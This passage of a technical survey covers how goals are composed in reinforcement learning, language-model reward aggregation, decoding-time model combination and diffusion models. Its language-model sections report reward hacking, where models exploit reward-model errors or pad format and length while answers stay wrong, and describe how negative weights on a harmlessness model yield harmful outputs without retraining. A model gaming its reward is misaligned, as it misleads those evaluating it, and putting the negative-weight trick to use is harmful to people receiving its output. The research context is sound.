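Composition does much worse when one action can lead to several end states. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof construct a problem with n end states and a single decision. For every non-empty set of end states, there is an action that leads to each member with equal probability. An action for a set of size k carries a penalty of 0.5/k², so more precise actions have larger penalties. (The paper's definition omits the minus sign, but the proof includes it.) Desired end states give a reward of 1, and the others give 0.

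The table gives the expected return for three of the seven actions when there are three end states.

| Action leads to | Cost | Task wants A | Task wants A or B | Task wants A, B or C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.500 | **0.500** | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| A or B | 0.125 | 0.375 | **0.875** | 0.875 |
| A, B or C | 0.056 | 0.278 | 0.611 | **0.944** |

The best action always leads to exactly the task's set of desired end states. An action that leads to a smaller set incurs a larger penalty for no benefit, and one that leads to a larger set risks an unwanted end state. So with n end states, each of the 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty sets has a different best action, which makes 1,023 actions for ten end states.

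Extended value functions fail here because they penalise the agent for finishing anywhere except the one end state it intended. If the task is to reach A or B, an action that leads to each half the time has a 50% chance of a penalty, whichever one the agent intends. The composed policy therefore gives up 0.5 in reward to reach a single end state for certain, and ends up with 0.5 instead of 0.875. The same error kept van Niekerk and colleagues' maximum from selecting an action that always reached either purple or blue.

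Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof conclude that no method can always find the best action by taking a maximum or weighted average over the Q-functions of a small set of policies. A different compact method could still work in their one-decision problem. An agent could store each action's cost and its chance of reaching each end state, then add up the chances for the end states it wants. This stops working in longer problems, because the chances after an early action depend on the agent's later actions, which depend on the end states it wants.

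### Learning new tasks over a lifetime

*Generalisation in Lifelong Reinforcement Learning through Logical Composition* (2022) gives an algorithm that lets an agent facing a series of new tasks decide whether it can already solve each one. If the agent can express the new task in terms of tasks it has learned, it composes a solution immediately. Otherwise it learns the task separately, using the composed policy as a starting estimate to speed up learning. The paper proves bounds on how well a transferred policy performs and on how many tasks the agent must learn to cover a given distribution of tasks. According to Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof, in random environments the composed policy is guaranteed only to come within a certain distance of the optimum.

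In a deterministic environment with two-valued rewards, the collapse means an agent that can reach every end state doesn't need to learn new routes for a new task. It still has to find out which end states the task rewards.

### Instructions that unfold over time

Boolean operations on end states can't express an order of events, such as "press a button, then go to a cylinder, and never enter a blue region". *Skill Machines* (Nangue Tasse, Jarvis and colleagues, 2022) extends the method to linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as "eventually", "always" and "until".

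Software first converts the instruction into a finite state machine, a diagram of the task's stages and the conditions for moving between them. In the example, pressing a button starts the next stage, reaching a cylinder then completes the task, and entering a blue region at any point means failure. At each stage, a planner picks which condition the agent should satisfy and which to avoid. The agent then combines extended value functions it has already learned into one for that stage.

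The algebra needs an addition to handle avoidance, because the original tasks concern only where the agent finishes. Nangue Tasse and colleagues add a record of the constraints the agent has broken. Pressing a button after crossing a blue region then counts as a different end state from pressing it without crossing the region, so the usual operations can distinguish the two. The number of possible end states grows quickly. Three features and one constraint give 16 combinations, while ten features and one constraint give 2,048, although many of these may never occur.

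The paper proves that the composed policy completes the task if transitions are deterministic and the agent can satisfy every condition in the machine from any state. An action that the agent can't undo, such as locking itself out of a room, can violate the second requirement. The policy may also take longer than necessary because it plans each stage separately. For example, an agent that has to take coffee to an office will choose a coffee machine 3 steps away and 12 from the office over one 5 steps away and 2 from the office, so it takes 15 steps instead of 7. The paper also proves that some choice of composed skills is always optimal, but finding it can require more learning.

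In a simulated office, the agent spent 100,000 steps learning 11 basic skills. It then performed nearly optimally on four tasks without further training, including a long one that involved delivering mail, delivering coffee and patrolling the rooms. Ordinary Q-learning failed completely on that task in 400,000 steps. Letting the agent continue to learn from its composed policy gave the best results overall. These results are averages over 60 runs. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof later found that learning 13 functions for the same office worked no better than learning only the universal and empty ones.

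In the video game, composed policies performed close to optimally on average over 100 runs, but sometimes failed on the two tasks with the hardest constraints. Nangue Tasse and colleagues attribute this to small errors that compound from stage to stage. The guarantee applies to exact value functions, so it doesn't ensure that an agent using learned value functions will obey a constraint.

### Avoiding regions along the way

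The original algebra finds the shortest route to an end state, even if that route crosses regions the agent should avoid. Leahy, Mann and Serlin (2023), in *Safety-Aware Task Composition for Discrete and Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, propose two ways to make routes safer. A "minimum-violation" route crosses as few unwanted regions as possible, whichever they are. A "prioritised safety" route first avoids particular regions, then minimises how many other unwanted regions it crosses.

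Both use a scale of penalties, each many times larger than the one before. If the penalty for a step is 0.1 and the multiplier is 50, the penalty is 5 for crossing an unwanted region and 250 for crossing a region that the agent must avoid. The multiplier has to exceed the number of steps in the longest route the agent might need, so that a detour always has a smaller total penalty than a violation.

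Leahy and colleagues prove that "and", "or" and "not" all preserve minimum-violation routes in deterministic environments. This follows from the formula Q̄ = G + r, because the penalty for crossing a region depends on where the agent intends to finish but not on the task. The best route to each end state is therefore still the same in every task, so the two-function collapse should apply here too.

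Prioritised safety breaks this pattern, because the best route to an end state depends on which regions the task forbids. Suppose there are three routes to a parcel, one each through regions A, B and D, and the route through D is the longest. A policy that avoids A goes through B, and a policy that avoids B goes through A. Avoiding both requires the route through D, which neither policy takes. An agent that combines the two policies may start towards A, turn back, start towards B and turn back again. This happens because each stored value is correct only if the agent then follows that task's own best route. Adding Q-functions fails for the same reason when goals conflict.

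Leahy and colleagues confirm that such combinations can cause endless loops. Their guarantee for prioritised safety therefore covers only "and" and "or", and requires one of two further conditions. Either the agent uses only one avoidance policy at a time, and so must learn "avoid A and B" as a single task, or the designer knows how many unwanted regions a route may have to cross and the agent stores additional routes. "Not" also requires separate training, because reflecting the values of a policy that seeks region A doesn't produce a policy that avoids A on the way to somewhere else.

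Minimum-violation composition has also been adapted to continuous actions such as forces, where an agent can't list every action and compare values. For each intended end state, the agent compares the values of its two stored policies and follows the one with the lower value for "and" or the higher value for "or". Demonstrations in a physics simulation with coloured spheres and boxes used the best policies from four training runs, so they show that the method can work but not how reliably. The safety penalties made training harder, and the agents first had to learn to reach end states without them.

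## Combining goals in language models

Text generation has deterministic transitions and developers usually don't discount later rewards, so it meets two of the conditions behind the exact results above. Most developers want one language model to meet several goals, such as being helpful and harmless. They can combine these goals during training by merging the rewards, or during generation by merging the outputs of several trained models.

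### Products over whole responses

Developers often start from a base model that already writes fluent answers. They train it to earn a higher reward, with a penalty for the KL divergence between the new model and the base. The base model is the reference policy π₀, and the weight on the penalty is the temperature α. For a prompt x and a response y, the best possible model is

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/α)

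This is the success-conditioned path distribution from earlier, where the path is a whole response. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) therefore treats this kind of training as approximate Bayesian inference, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof of the equivalence.

When developers add several rewards, each one acts as an expert that scores complete responses. According to *SAW* (2026), the standard practice is to use a weighted sum with fixed weights.

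Whether that sum expresses "good on both" depends on what the rewards measure. Developers usually learn a reward from people's comparisons of pairs of responses. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that people prefer y to another response y′ is σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ is the logistic sigmoid. If y′ is a fixed reference response and p is the probability that people prefer y to it, then exp(r(y) − r(y′)) equals the odds, p/(1 − p). Adding raw rewards at temperature 1 therefore multiplies odds rather than probabilities.

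### Rewards as chances of being good

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, call a response good on a property if people would prefer it to a reference response. They replace each reward with the log-probability of being good:

u(x, y) = log σ(r(x, y) − r_ref(x))

The sum of these terms is the log-probability that the response is good on every property, if the judgements are independent given the prompt and the response. This is product composition with the sigmoid link that Piray uses, centred on a reference.

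The table compares three responses at temperature 1. The first two use probabilities from an example by Wang and colleagues.

| Chance of being helpful | Chance of being harmless | Raw rewards added (product of odds) | Transformed rewards added (product of probabilities) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 81 | 0.81 |
| 0.99 | 0.45 | 81 | 0.45 |
| 0.999 | 0.1 | 111 | 0.10 |

The raw sum doesn't distinguish between the first two responses, and it ranks the third response first even though that response is probably harmful. Odds have no upper limit, so high enough odds of being helpful can outweigh any failure on harmlessness. Multiplying probabilities prevents this. No probability can exceed 1, so a response with a 0.1 chance of being harmless can't score above 0.1.

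The transformation also reduces the gain from improving a response that is already good. Raising the probability of success from 0.99 to 0.999 multiplies the odds by about 10 but the probability by only about 1.01. A learned reward model probably can't detect such a small improvement reliably, so training on raw rewards can push the language model hard towards differences that are mostly noise.

A milder failure on one goal can still offset a worse failure on another. When p is small, it nearly equals the odds, so far below the reference the transformed sum behaves like the raw sum. A response with a 0.02 chance of meeting each of two goals scores the same as one with chances of 0.2 and 0.002.

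The reference is necessary because comparisons determine only differences in reward. Adding a constant to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change which responses the raw sum favors, but it does change the log-sigmoid, much as an arbitrary offset changes a mixture. The reference also works like a weight, since lowering it for helpfulness makes that reward level off sooner, so training concentrates on harmlessness.

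### Testing the transformed sum

Wang and colleagues trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 to be helpful and harmless, using a separate reward model for each property. A larger model then judged the responses. A response won if it beat the starting model's median response on both properties. For the comparison, they tried nine weightings of the raw rewards and kept the best.

The transformed sum won more often, both in reinforcement learning and in picking the highest-scoring of up to 191 responses. With raw rewards, reinforcement learning produced worse models as training moved them further from the starting model, a sign of reward hacking (exploiting errors in the reward model). The transformed sum also did better when the model stayed close to its starting point and had little opportunity for reward hacking. Wang and colleagues attribute that part of the gain to the "and" effect.

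In tests with one reward at a time, models trained on raw rewards increasingly wrote lists or told users to consult a professional. The transformation reduced both. For helpfulness, subtracting the reference without the log-sigmoid made no difference, and using the log-sigmoid with the same reference value for every prompt made the results worse.

The measure of success suits the method because it counts responses that pass a threshold on both properties, which is what the transformed reward is designed to encourage. The judge was also trained on the same human comparisons as the reward models, so it could miss errors that they share.

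### Nonlinear rules in newer training methods

*Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes an alternative to the fixed weighted sum. It addresses profile aliasing, in which different sets of rewards give the same total, as with the two responses that scored 81. In mathematical reasoning, a model can raise its total quickly by improving format and length while its answers stay wrong. The proposed method adjusts the aggregation during training according to how far each reward falls short, how unstable it is and how much it has recently improved. Any rule that outputs one number, including a product, has some aliasing, so the choice of rule determines which failures the total can hide.

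*C-MORAL* (Gao, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) combines goals in drug design by multiplying scores. Its language model rewrites a molecule to improve some properties while keeping others within a narrow range. A sigmoid converts each property to a score between 0 and 1, and the reward is the geometric mean of the scores. A molecule with scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 has a higher arithmetic mean than one with four scores of 0.65 (0.70 versus 0.65), but its geometric mean is only 0.52, so the balanced molecule gets the higher reward.

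This ranks molecules the same way as adding log-sigmoid scores, but the reward is the mean itself, not its logarithm. A score near zero therefore lowers the reward by only a limited amount, whereas the logarithm would fall without limit as the score approached zero.

A second version normalises each property's scores within a group of candidate molecules, then combines the results Aₚ with a smooth minimum, −log Σₚ exp(−Aₚ). This is a log-sum-exp with the signs reversed. The table gives the share of molecules that improved the targeted properties while maintaining the others. This share was 33.7 per cent for the starting model.

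| Aggregation | Version with one combined reward | Version with separate normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 24.2% | 9.5% |
| Geometric mean or smooth minimum | 39.7% | 37.3% |
| The same, with sigmoid scores | 48.9% | 47.0% |

Both nonlinear rules did much better than the arithmetic mean, which left the model worse than before training. However, Gao and colleagues don't report results for an arithmetic mean of sigmoid scores, so the arithmetic mean may have failed partly because the properties were measured on different scales. The same software predicted the molecules' properties during training and in the final test, so the success rates don't measure how the molecules would behave in a laboratory.

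For some uses, a model should cover both goals across different responses instead of compromising in each one. In *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (2026), one reward favours short answers and another favours long ones. Training on their average produced only medium-length answers, like outcome B in the two-door example. The paper's nonlinear objective instead trains a model for a system that generates several answers and keeps the best one for a particular user. That model produced both short and long answers. If half its answers are short, four samples include at least one short answer 94 per cent of the time.

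### Combining separately trained models

Retraining for every weighting is expensive. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, train one model per goal and combine them while generating text. For two goals with weights w and 1 − w, the best model for the averaged reward is

π(y | x) ∝ π₁(y | x)^w π₂(y | x)^(1−w)

Because the weights sum to one, the formula doesn't need to divide by the base model's probabilities. Calculating the combined score for every possible response is impractical, so Shi and colleagues apply the same rule to one token at a time and always take the token with the highest score.

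Their method earned 12.8 per cent more reward than averaging the models' parameters when helpfulness, harmlessness and humour had equal weights. It did worse than retraining when balancing harmlessness against humour. They also combined three models, one specialised in code, one in safety and one in general answer quality.

| Model, or weights on code, safety and quality | General reasoning | Maths | Coding | Toxicity (lower is better) |
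|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code model | 49.1 | 33.0 | 41.7 | 5.0 |
| Safety model | 48.3 | 45.5 | 26.2 | 0.0 |
| Quality model | 49.4 | 49.5 | 27.4 | 1.1 |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.34 | 55.7 | 48.5 | 22.0 | 0.01 |
| 0.57, 0.10, 0.33 | 55.0 | 49.0 | 35.4 | 0.63 |
| 0.75, 0.10, 0.15 | 53.0 | 44.0 | 45.1 | 0.58 |

The last combination beat the code model on all four measures and beat all three models at coding and general reasoning. With equal weights, though, the combination was worse at coding than any of its components, so the weights need testing.

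The method also accepts negative weights, which flip the sign of a reward. With weights of 5 on helpfulness and −4 on harmlessness, the harmlessness score fell from −8.3 to −14.9, and the model gave harmful answers. Anyone with access to a model trained to be harmless can therefore use it to make another model more harmful without further training.

### What next-token products leave out

Shi and colleagues acknowledge that applying a whole-response rule token by token may reduce performance. Their bound on the loss from imperfect component models covers the product over whole responses, not the greedy token-by-token version. The underlying problem with the token-by-token version is the same covariance that makes sums of Q-functions inaccurate.

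For example, suppose one prompt asks for a favourite physicist and another for a favourite author, and we want answers that suit both. We assume there are only three possible answers to keep the numbers simple.

| Answer | Physicist prompt | Author prompt | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carl Sagan | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.0400 |
| a physicist I know | 0.79 | 0.01 | 0.0079 |
| a novelist I know | 0.01 | 0.79 | 0.0079 |

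Multiplying the probabilities of whole answers and rescaling gives "Carl Sagan" a probability of 72 per cent. But both prompts give the first word "a" a probability of 0.8 and "Carl" only 0.2, so a token-level product starts with "Carl" just 6 per cent of the time, since 0.04/(0.04 + 0.64) is about 0.06. After "a", every ending is unlikely under one of the prompts, but token-level sampling cannot go back and change the first word.

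The missing factor is the overlap between the two models' continuations:

Σ p₁(rest | text so far) × p₂(rest | text so far)

This is the chance that the two models would write the same ending if each wrote one independently, as in Hinton's procedure. It is 1 after "Carl" and about 0.025 after "a". Multiplying the first-word scores by these chances leaves "Carl" at 0.04 and reduces "a" from 0.64 to 0.016, which restores the 72 per cent.

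Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, ran this test on a real language model, GPT-2, from 2019. They generated 200 completions and compared their scores with their probabilities under a single prompt that asked for someone who was both a physicist and an author. The correlation was 0.96 when the probabilities of whole completions were multiplied and 0.09 when probabilities were multiplied token by token. The token-level scores gave too much weight to generic completions such as "a great guy" and too little to "Carl Sagan". The 200 completions came from a token-level search, so the experiment compares the two scoring methods only on those completions.

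### Looking ahead while generating

A network can learn the missing information. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) trains a network called a twist function to score unfinished responses. The ideal twist function gives the desirability of the unfinished text, so weighting the base model's next-token probabilities by it produces the correct distribution. For two goals, this desirability is Z₁₂, which separately stored values don't provide. However, each new combination of goals needs a new twist function.

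A learned twist will contain errors, so Zhao and colleagues pair it with sequential Monte Carlo. The procedure keeps many unfinished responses, called particles, and extends each by one token. It then copies the particles whose scores have risen and drops those whose scores have fallen. The final step uses each finished response's actual likelihood of success, so the results approach the correct distribution as the number of particles grows, even if the twist is inaccurate.

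Chan and colleagues avoid learning a twist by scoring each particle with the combined probability of the text so far under the component models. This score doesn't account for how the text might continue, so it corrects a mistake only after the models' predictions have begun to differ. In the example, a particle that starts with "a" loses about 97.5 per cent of its weight when the ending appears, and copies of "Carl" particles can then replace it. But if only 6 per cent of particles start with "Carl", a group of 10 has a 55 per cent chance of containing none. With 100 particles, that chance is 0.2 per cent. An accurate twist would have lowered the score of "a" immediately.

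### Mixtures and unions

Whole responses can be mixed without looking ahead by blending the models' next-word probabilities, with each model's weight proportional to wₖ × pₖ(text so far). Here wₖ is model k's starting weight and pₖ is the probability it gives the text. With fixed weights, the blend can switch models in the middle of a sentence. Suppose one model writes in French and another in English, they start with equal weights, and they give a French first word probabilities of 0.1 and 0.001. After that word, updating reduces the English model's weight from 50 per cent to 1 per cent.

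This mixture averages trained models rather than likelihoods, so it has no bias towards easy goals and is equivalent to drawing one model at random at the start and keeping it. If two models answer correctly 60 and 80 per cent of the time, an equal mixture of them is correct 70 per cent of the time. Chan and colleagues point out that a mixture can't be correct more often than its best component.

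Multiplying two models' probabilities and normalizing the result can give the right answer a higher probability than either model does. Suppose each model gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 and gives the remaining 0.4 to a different wrong answer. The product rules out both wrong answers because each has zero probability under one of the models, so the right answer's probability rises to 1. But if both models give the 0.4 to the same wrong answer, a product with equal weights summing to one leaves the right answer at 0.6.

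*Controlled Text Generation via Language Model Arithmetic* (Dekoninck, Fischer and colleagues, 2023) presents formulas that users can write to add, subtract and join models. Adding models multiplies their token probabilities. Joining two models with the union operator takes the larger of their probabilities for each token and rescales, so a token can be likely even if only one model gives it a high probability. The operator applies to one token at a time, so a single response can draw on both models, whereas a mixture of whole responses would take each response from one model. When a human persona was joined with an alien one, the generated text included a greeting to a "fellow human" and then a mention of beings from a numbered Earth.

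The union also makes subtraction more selective. To reduce toxicity, Dekoninck and colleagues prompt a copy of the model, M, to be toxic, and generate text from

M − 0.96 union(M_toxic, M)

If the toxic prompt doesn't make a token more likely, the formula leaves the token's relative probability unchanged. If the prompt does, the formula multiplies the token's probability by (M/M_toxic)²⁴ before rescaling, where the exponent 24 is 0.96/(1 − 0.96). A token that the toxic prompt makes 10 per cent more likely loses about 90 per cent of its probability, which is close to a veto.

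This lowered the toxicity score of Llama 2, an older open model, from 0.288 to 0.201 on replies to 2,000 toxic forum posts. The best previous method, which subtracts the toxic model across all tokens, reached 0.208. Adding a toxicity classifier reduced the lowest score to 0.162. In comparisons without the classifier, GPT-4 rated the union method's replies better in 40 per cent of cases and the earlier method's better in 38 per cent. The union method's advantage was small on this model but larger on two others.

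Chan and colleagues place products, mixtures and maximums in one family, the generalised means:

(Σₖ wₖ pₖ(y)^τ)^(1/τ)

If the models share a base, it appears once for any value of τ. The combined reward is then a log-sum-exp at temperature α/τ, apart from a constant for each goal. A designer can therefore change how the goals combine without changing α, which controls how far the model departs from the base. Applied to the likelihoods in the two-door example with equal weights, the family gives:

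| τ | Rule | A or C | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −∞ | Minimum | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| −1 | Harmonic mean | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| 0 | Geometric mean (product) | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 1 | Arithmetic mean (mixture) | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 2 | Quadratic mean | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| +∞ | Maximum | 0.90 | 0.40 |

The compromise B ranks first when τ is below ½, and the specialised outcomes rank first above it.

Chan and colleagues tested the minimum, product, mixture and maximum on five tasks, including maths problems and database queries. They combined either two prompts for one model or two different models, with 10 particles and five random seeds. Combinations usually beat the better component, except on multiple-choice questions. The minimum did best overall, and rules that favour agreement between the components generally outperformed averaging. Closer approximations to the whole-response distribution mostly came with higher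 accuracy for the minimum and product, but the relationship was weak and mostly negative for the mixture and maximum.

These scores measure the probability that a randomly sampled response is correct, and the limit on mixtures applies to that measure. A system that always returns the most probable answer can still gain from averaging. If two models assign the highest probability to the right answer on different sets of questions, their average may do so on both sets.

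## Combining goals in diffusion models and robot policies

Diffusion models generate images and robot movements by gradually removing noise. Like language models combined token by token, they are hard to multiply exactly. Their outputs can be combined while still noisy, but multiplying two noisy distributions doesn't give the same result as multiplying the clean ones and then adding noise.

### Energies and scores

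An energy-based model gives each outcome x an energy E(x) and a probability proportional to exp(−E(x)), so −E(x) corresponds to reward divided by temperature. Multiplying the probabilities from two such models adds their energies, but energy-based models are hard to train and sample from.

Diffusion models are easier to train and use. Training adds varying amounts of random noise to examples and teaches a network to remove it. To generate a sample, the network starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. At each noise level it follows the score, which is the gradient of the log-density of the noisy examples and points towards more probable outcomes.

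Du, Li and Mordatch combined energy-based image models by product, mixture and negation in 2020. *Compositional Visual Generation with Composable Diffusion Models* (2022) then defined "and" and "not" for diffusion models. If s₁ and s₂ are the scores for two conditions, the operations are:

| Operation | Density, before rescaling | Usual rule for scores |
|---|---|---|
| Product ("a horse" and "a beach") | p₁p₂ | s₁ + s₂ |
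| Mixture ("a beach" or "a plain") | ½p₁ + ½p₂ | needs the densities too |
| Negation ("a horse" but not "sunny") | p₁/p₂^α | s₁ − αs₂ |

When both conditions share an unconditional model, the product formula divides out the extra copy of that model, just as products of path distributions have to divide out the extra copy of the reference policy. Negation here corresponds to flipping the sign of a reward, not to subtracting a likelihood from 1.

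### Why adding scores misses the product

To generate samples from a product, a diffusion model needs the score of the noised product at every noise level. That means multiplying the clean densities q₁ and q₂ first and adding noise afterwards. Adding the two models' scores does this in the opposite order. At a noisy point x, the two densities are

Noised product: E[q₁(x₀) q₂(x₀)]

Product of noised densities: E[q₁(x₀)] × E[q₂(x₀)]

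where the clean point x₀ is scattered around x with the variance of the noise. The gap between them is a covariance, as it was for sums of soft Q-functions.

For example, let q₁ and q₂ be bell curves with variance 1, centred at −1 and 1. Their product is a bell curve centred at 0 with variance ½. Noise of variance v widens each component to variance 1 + v, but widens the product to ½ + v. The scores are therefore

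Sum of the scores: −(x + 1)/(1 + v) − (x − 1)/(1 + v) = −2x/(1 + v)

Score of the noised product: −x/(½ + v)

The table gives these scores at x = 1, along with the score for an equal mixture.

| Noise variance | Sum of the scores | Noised product | Noised mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.00 | −2.00 | −0.24 |
| 1 | −1.00 | −0.67 | −0.27 |
| 4 | −0.40 | −0.22 | −0.16 |
| 9 | −0.20 | −0.11 | −0.09 |

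The sum is correct only when no noise is left. At high noise levels it pulls samples towards the centre almost twice as hard as it should. With the standard random sampler, the variance S of the samples satisfies dS/dv = 4S/(1 + v) − 1. Starting from nearly pure noise, the solution is S = (1 + v)/3, so the finished samples have variance ⅓ instead of ½. Smaller steps would not fix this, because the sampler follows the wrong score.

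In this example, averaging the scores gives −x/(1 + v), which is the correct score for the geometric mean of the two curves at every noise level. This depends on the curves having equal variances. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) notes that averaging scores typically doesn't produce samples from a product of experts.

### Mixtures have an exact score

Adding noise to a mixture gives the same density as mixing the noised components, because both operations are linear. The mixture's score is therefore a weighted average of the component scores:

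s(x) = Σₖ mₖ(x) sₖ(x), where mₖ(x) = wₖpₖ(x) / Σⱼ wⱼpⱼ(x)

Here pₖ is the noised density of component k, and mₖ(x) is the posterior probability that x came from that component. The weights mₖ(x) have the same form as the blend weights for mixtures of goals. With noise of variance 1, the two components have posterior probabilities of 0.27 and 0.73 at x = 1, and their scores there are −1 and 0. The mixture's score is therefore −0.27, while a plain average of the two scores would be −0.5.

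Garipov, De Peuter and colleagues (2023) prove a general version of this formula in *Compositional Sculpting of Iterative Generative Processes*. The weights depend on the densities, but an ordinary diffusion model learns only the gradients of those densities, which leave out the constants that set each component's share. They get around this by training a classifier to estimate which model a noisy sample came from.

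### Correcting the samples

One remedy for products is to take extra sampling steps at each noise level. The summed score is exactly the score of the product of the noised densities, though not of the noised product. In the example, that product is a bell curve with variance (1 + v)/2, which shrinks to the correct ½ as the noise disappears. *Reduce, Reuse, Recycle* (Du, Durkan and colleagues, 2023) therefore holds the noise level fixed while samples make several small random moves guided by the summed score. This is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), and it lets the samples settle into each distribution before the noise level drops.

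In a two-dimensional test, the average log-likelihood of the samples under the true product was −6.47 with standard sampling and 1.79 with the simplest MCMC method. A standard sampler with as much computation as MCMC reached only −2.92.

Their test with images is harder to interpret. A model had learned to place one object at a given position, and they multiplied copies of it to place up to five. For models that learned an explicit energy, with five objects, the best MCMC method raised the share of images with every object in the right place from 51.0 to 72.7 per cent. With one object, when there was nothing to combine, it still raised the share from 71.0 to 91.6 per cent, so much of the benefit may come from better sampling in general. MCMC can also make generation five times slower, and learning an explicit energy doubles the memory and computation.

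*Feynman-Kac Correctors in Diffusion* (Skreta, Akhound-Sadegh and colleagues, 2025) keeps the summed score but generates many samples in parallel and reweights them along the way. For a plain product, a sample's log-weight changes at a rate proportional to s₁ · s₂, the inner product of the two scores. A sample therefore gains weight where the scores point in similar directions and loses weight where they point in opposing ones. The method then resamples according to these weights, as in sequential Monte Carlo for text.

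In the bell-curve example, the inner product is (x² − 1)/(1 + v)². Samples between −1 and 1 lose weight and those further out gain it, which raises the variance from ⅓ to the correct ½. For weighted averages, the log-weight instead falls in proportion to the squared difference between the scores. This resembles Hunt and colleagues' correction for averaged Q-functions, which also depends on how much the policies differ. The weights take little extra computation because the sampler already calculates both scores.

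Skreta and colleagues tested this by designing molecules to bind to two proteins at once. They used 14 pairs of proteins, and software predicted how strongly each molecule would bind to each protein. The predicted scores are negative, with lower scores for stronger binding, so a higher product of the two scores is better.

| Combined density | Average product of binding scores, no reweighting | With reweighting |
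|---|---|---|
| (p₁p₂)^½ | 64.3 | 64.1 |
| p₁p₂ | 69.0 | 69.8 |
| (p₁p₂)² | 68.1 | 75.5 |

Reweighting helped mainly with the sharpest density. For that density, it also reduced the share of valid and unique molecules from 94 to 88 per cent, since copying the best samples reduces variety. With images, a whole batch often came out nearly identical, so Skreta and colleagues had to keep one image per batch or weaken the weights.

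### Harmonic means and contrasts

Garipov and colleagues define two further operations by asking which model produced a sample. Suppose someone picks one of two models at random and generates x. Two observers then guess independently which model it was, each choosing model k with its posterior probability given x. If we keep only the samples where one observer names model 1 and the other names model 2, the result is the harmonic mean. If both name model 1, the result is the contrast. Before rescaling,

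Harmonic mean: p₁p₂ / (p₁ + p₂)

Contrast: p₁² / (p₁ + p₂)

The logarithm of the harmonic mean is log p₁ + log p₂ − log(p₁ + p₂). The last term is a log-sum-exp, so no weighted sum of the two log-densities can reproduce this expression for every pair of models, and the same is true of the contrast.

The table applies these operations to the path distributions from the two-door example.

| Outcome | Goal 1 alone | Goal 2 alone | Product | Harmonic mean | Contrast of goal 1 with goal 2 | Negation, p₁/p₂ |
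|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.66 | 0.89 |
| B | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Before rescaling, the harmonic mean is always between half the smaller density and the smaller density itself, so it behaves like a smooth minimum. Unlike the product, it returns the original model when applied to two copies of that model.

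The contrast also avoids a serious problem with negation. If we start with the bell curve centred at −1 and negate the one centred at 1, the result is centred at −3 when α = 0.5 and at −19 when α = 0.9. At α = 1 it can't be rescaled into a probability distribution, because dividing by a tiny density gives large values to outcomes just because they are far away. The contrast never exceeds p₁ before rescaling, and its average in this example is about −1.29.

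To sample from these distributions, Garipov and colleagues start with the exact mixture score and add the gradient of a classifier that predicts the observers' guesses. This method is exact if the classifier's probabilities are exact. The guesses are independent given the finished sample but not given a noisy one, so the classifier must learn their joint probability, just as an agent had to store the joint success function Z₁₂ to evaluate "both".

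They tested it on models that build molecules piece by piece, with separate models for binding to a protein, ease of synthesis and similarity to known drugs. Between 5 and 13 per cent of the molecules from each separate model scored highly on all three properties, compared with 49 per cent of those from the combination. In a test with three diffusion models, the first generated cyan digits below 4, the second generated digits below 2, and the third generated even digits below 4. Combining all three produced only cyan zeros. Contrasting the first model with the other two produced only cyan threes, because three is the only digit below 4 that neither of the other two generates.

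### Running several robot policies together

A diffusion policy generates a short sequence of robot movements from noise, based on what the robot's sensors detect. *PoCo* (2024) combines such policies without retraining, across different sensors, tools and constraints such as smooth movement. *Compose Your Policies!* (Cao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) takes a weighted average of two policies' scores and searches for the best weight by running the robot with each candidate. The table shows success rates averaged over six simulated two-armed tasks, such as hanging a mug and stacking bowls.

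| Policies combined | First alone | Second alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera images, 3D points | 46% | 65% | 70% |
| Language-guided model, camera images | 40% | 46% | 53% |
| Language-guided model, 3D points | 40% | 65% | 72% |

The policies in each pair attempted the same task, so combining them is closer to combining two estimates of one goal than to combining two goals. In their theory, Cao and colleagues treat each score as an estimate of one true score, and prove that some weighted average of the scores has an error no larger than that of the better estimate.

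The search for weights may also inflate the results, unless the final success rates come from fresh trials. Each rate comes from 100 trials. If nine weights were all equally good and their trials were independent, the best of the nine would look about 6 percentage points better than it was, which is about the size of the average gains. Luck is a less plausible explanation for the largest gain, which came from placing an empty cup. The two policies succeeded in 42 and 62 per cent of those trials, and the combination succeeded in 86 per cent.

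Averaging can also lower the success rate. In a task of hitting a block with a hammer, one policy always failed and the other succeeded 76 per cent of the time, but the best mixture of the two succeeded only 61 per cent of the time. On each of three tasks with a real robot, the combination succeeded one or two more times in 20 trials than the better policy, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

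Cao and colleagues also tried "and", which looks for movements that both policies consider equally likely, and "or", which samples from a mixture of the two. The operators performed almost identically. For one pair of policies with average success rates of 39 and 30 per cent, "and" reached 65 per cent and "or" reached 64 per cent, while plain averaging reached 41 per cent. On the hardest of these tasks, the separate policies succeeded in 2 and 3 per cent of attempts, and "or" in 44 per cent. A robot that drew one policy at random for each attempt could not have exceeded 3 per cent, though drawing again during an attempt could help. The similarity between the results for "and" and "or" suggests that much of the gain came from something they share, perhaps their sampling procedure, rather than from the logic of either operator.

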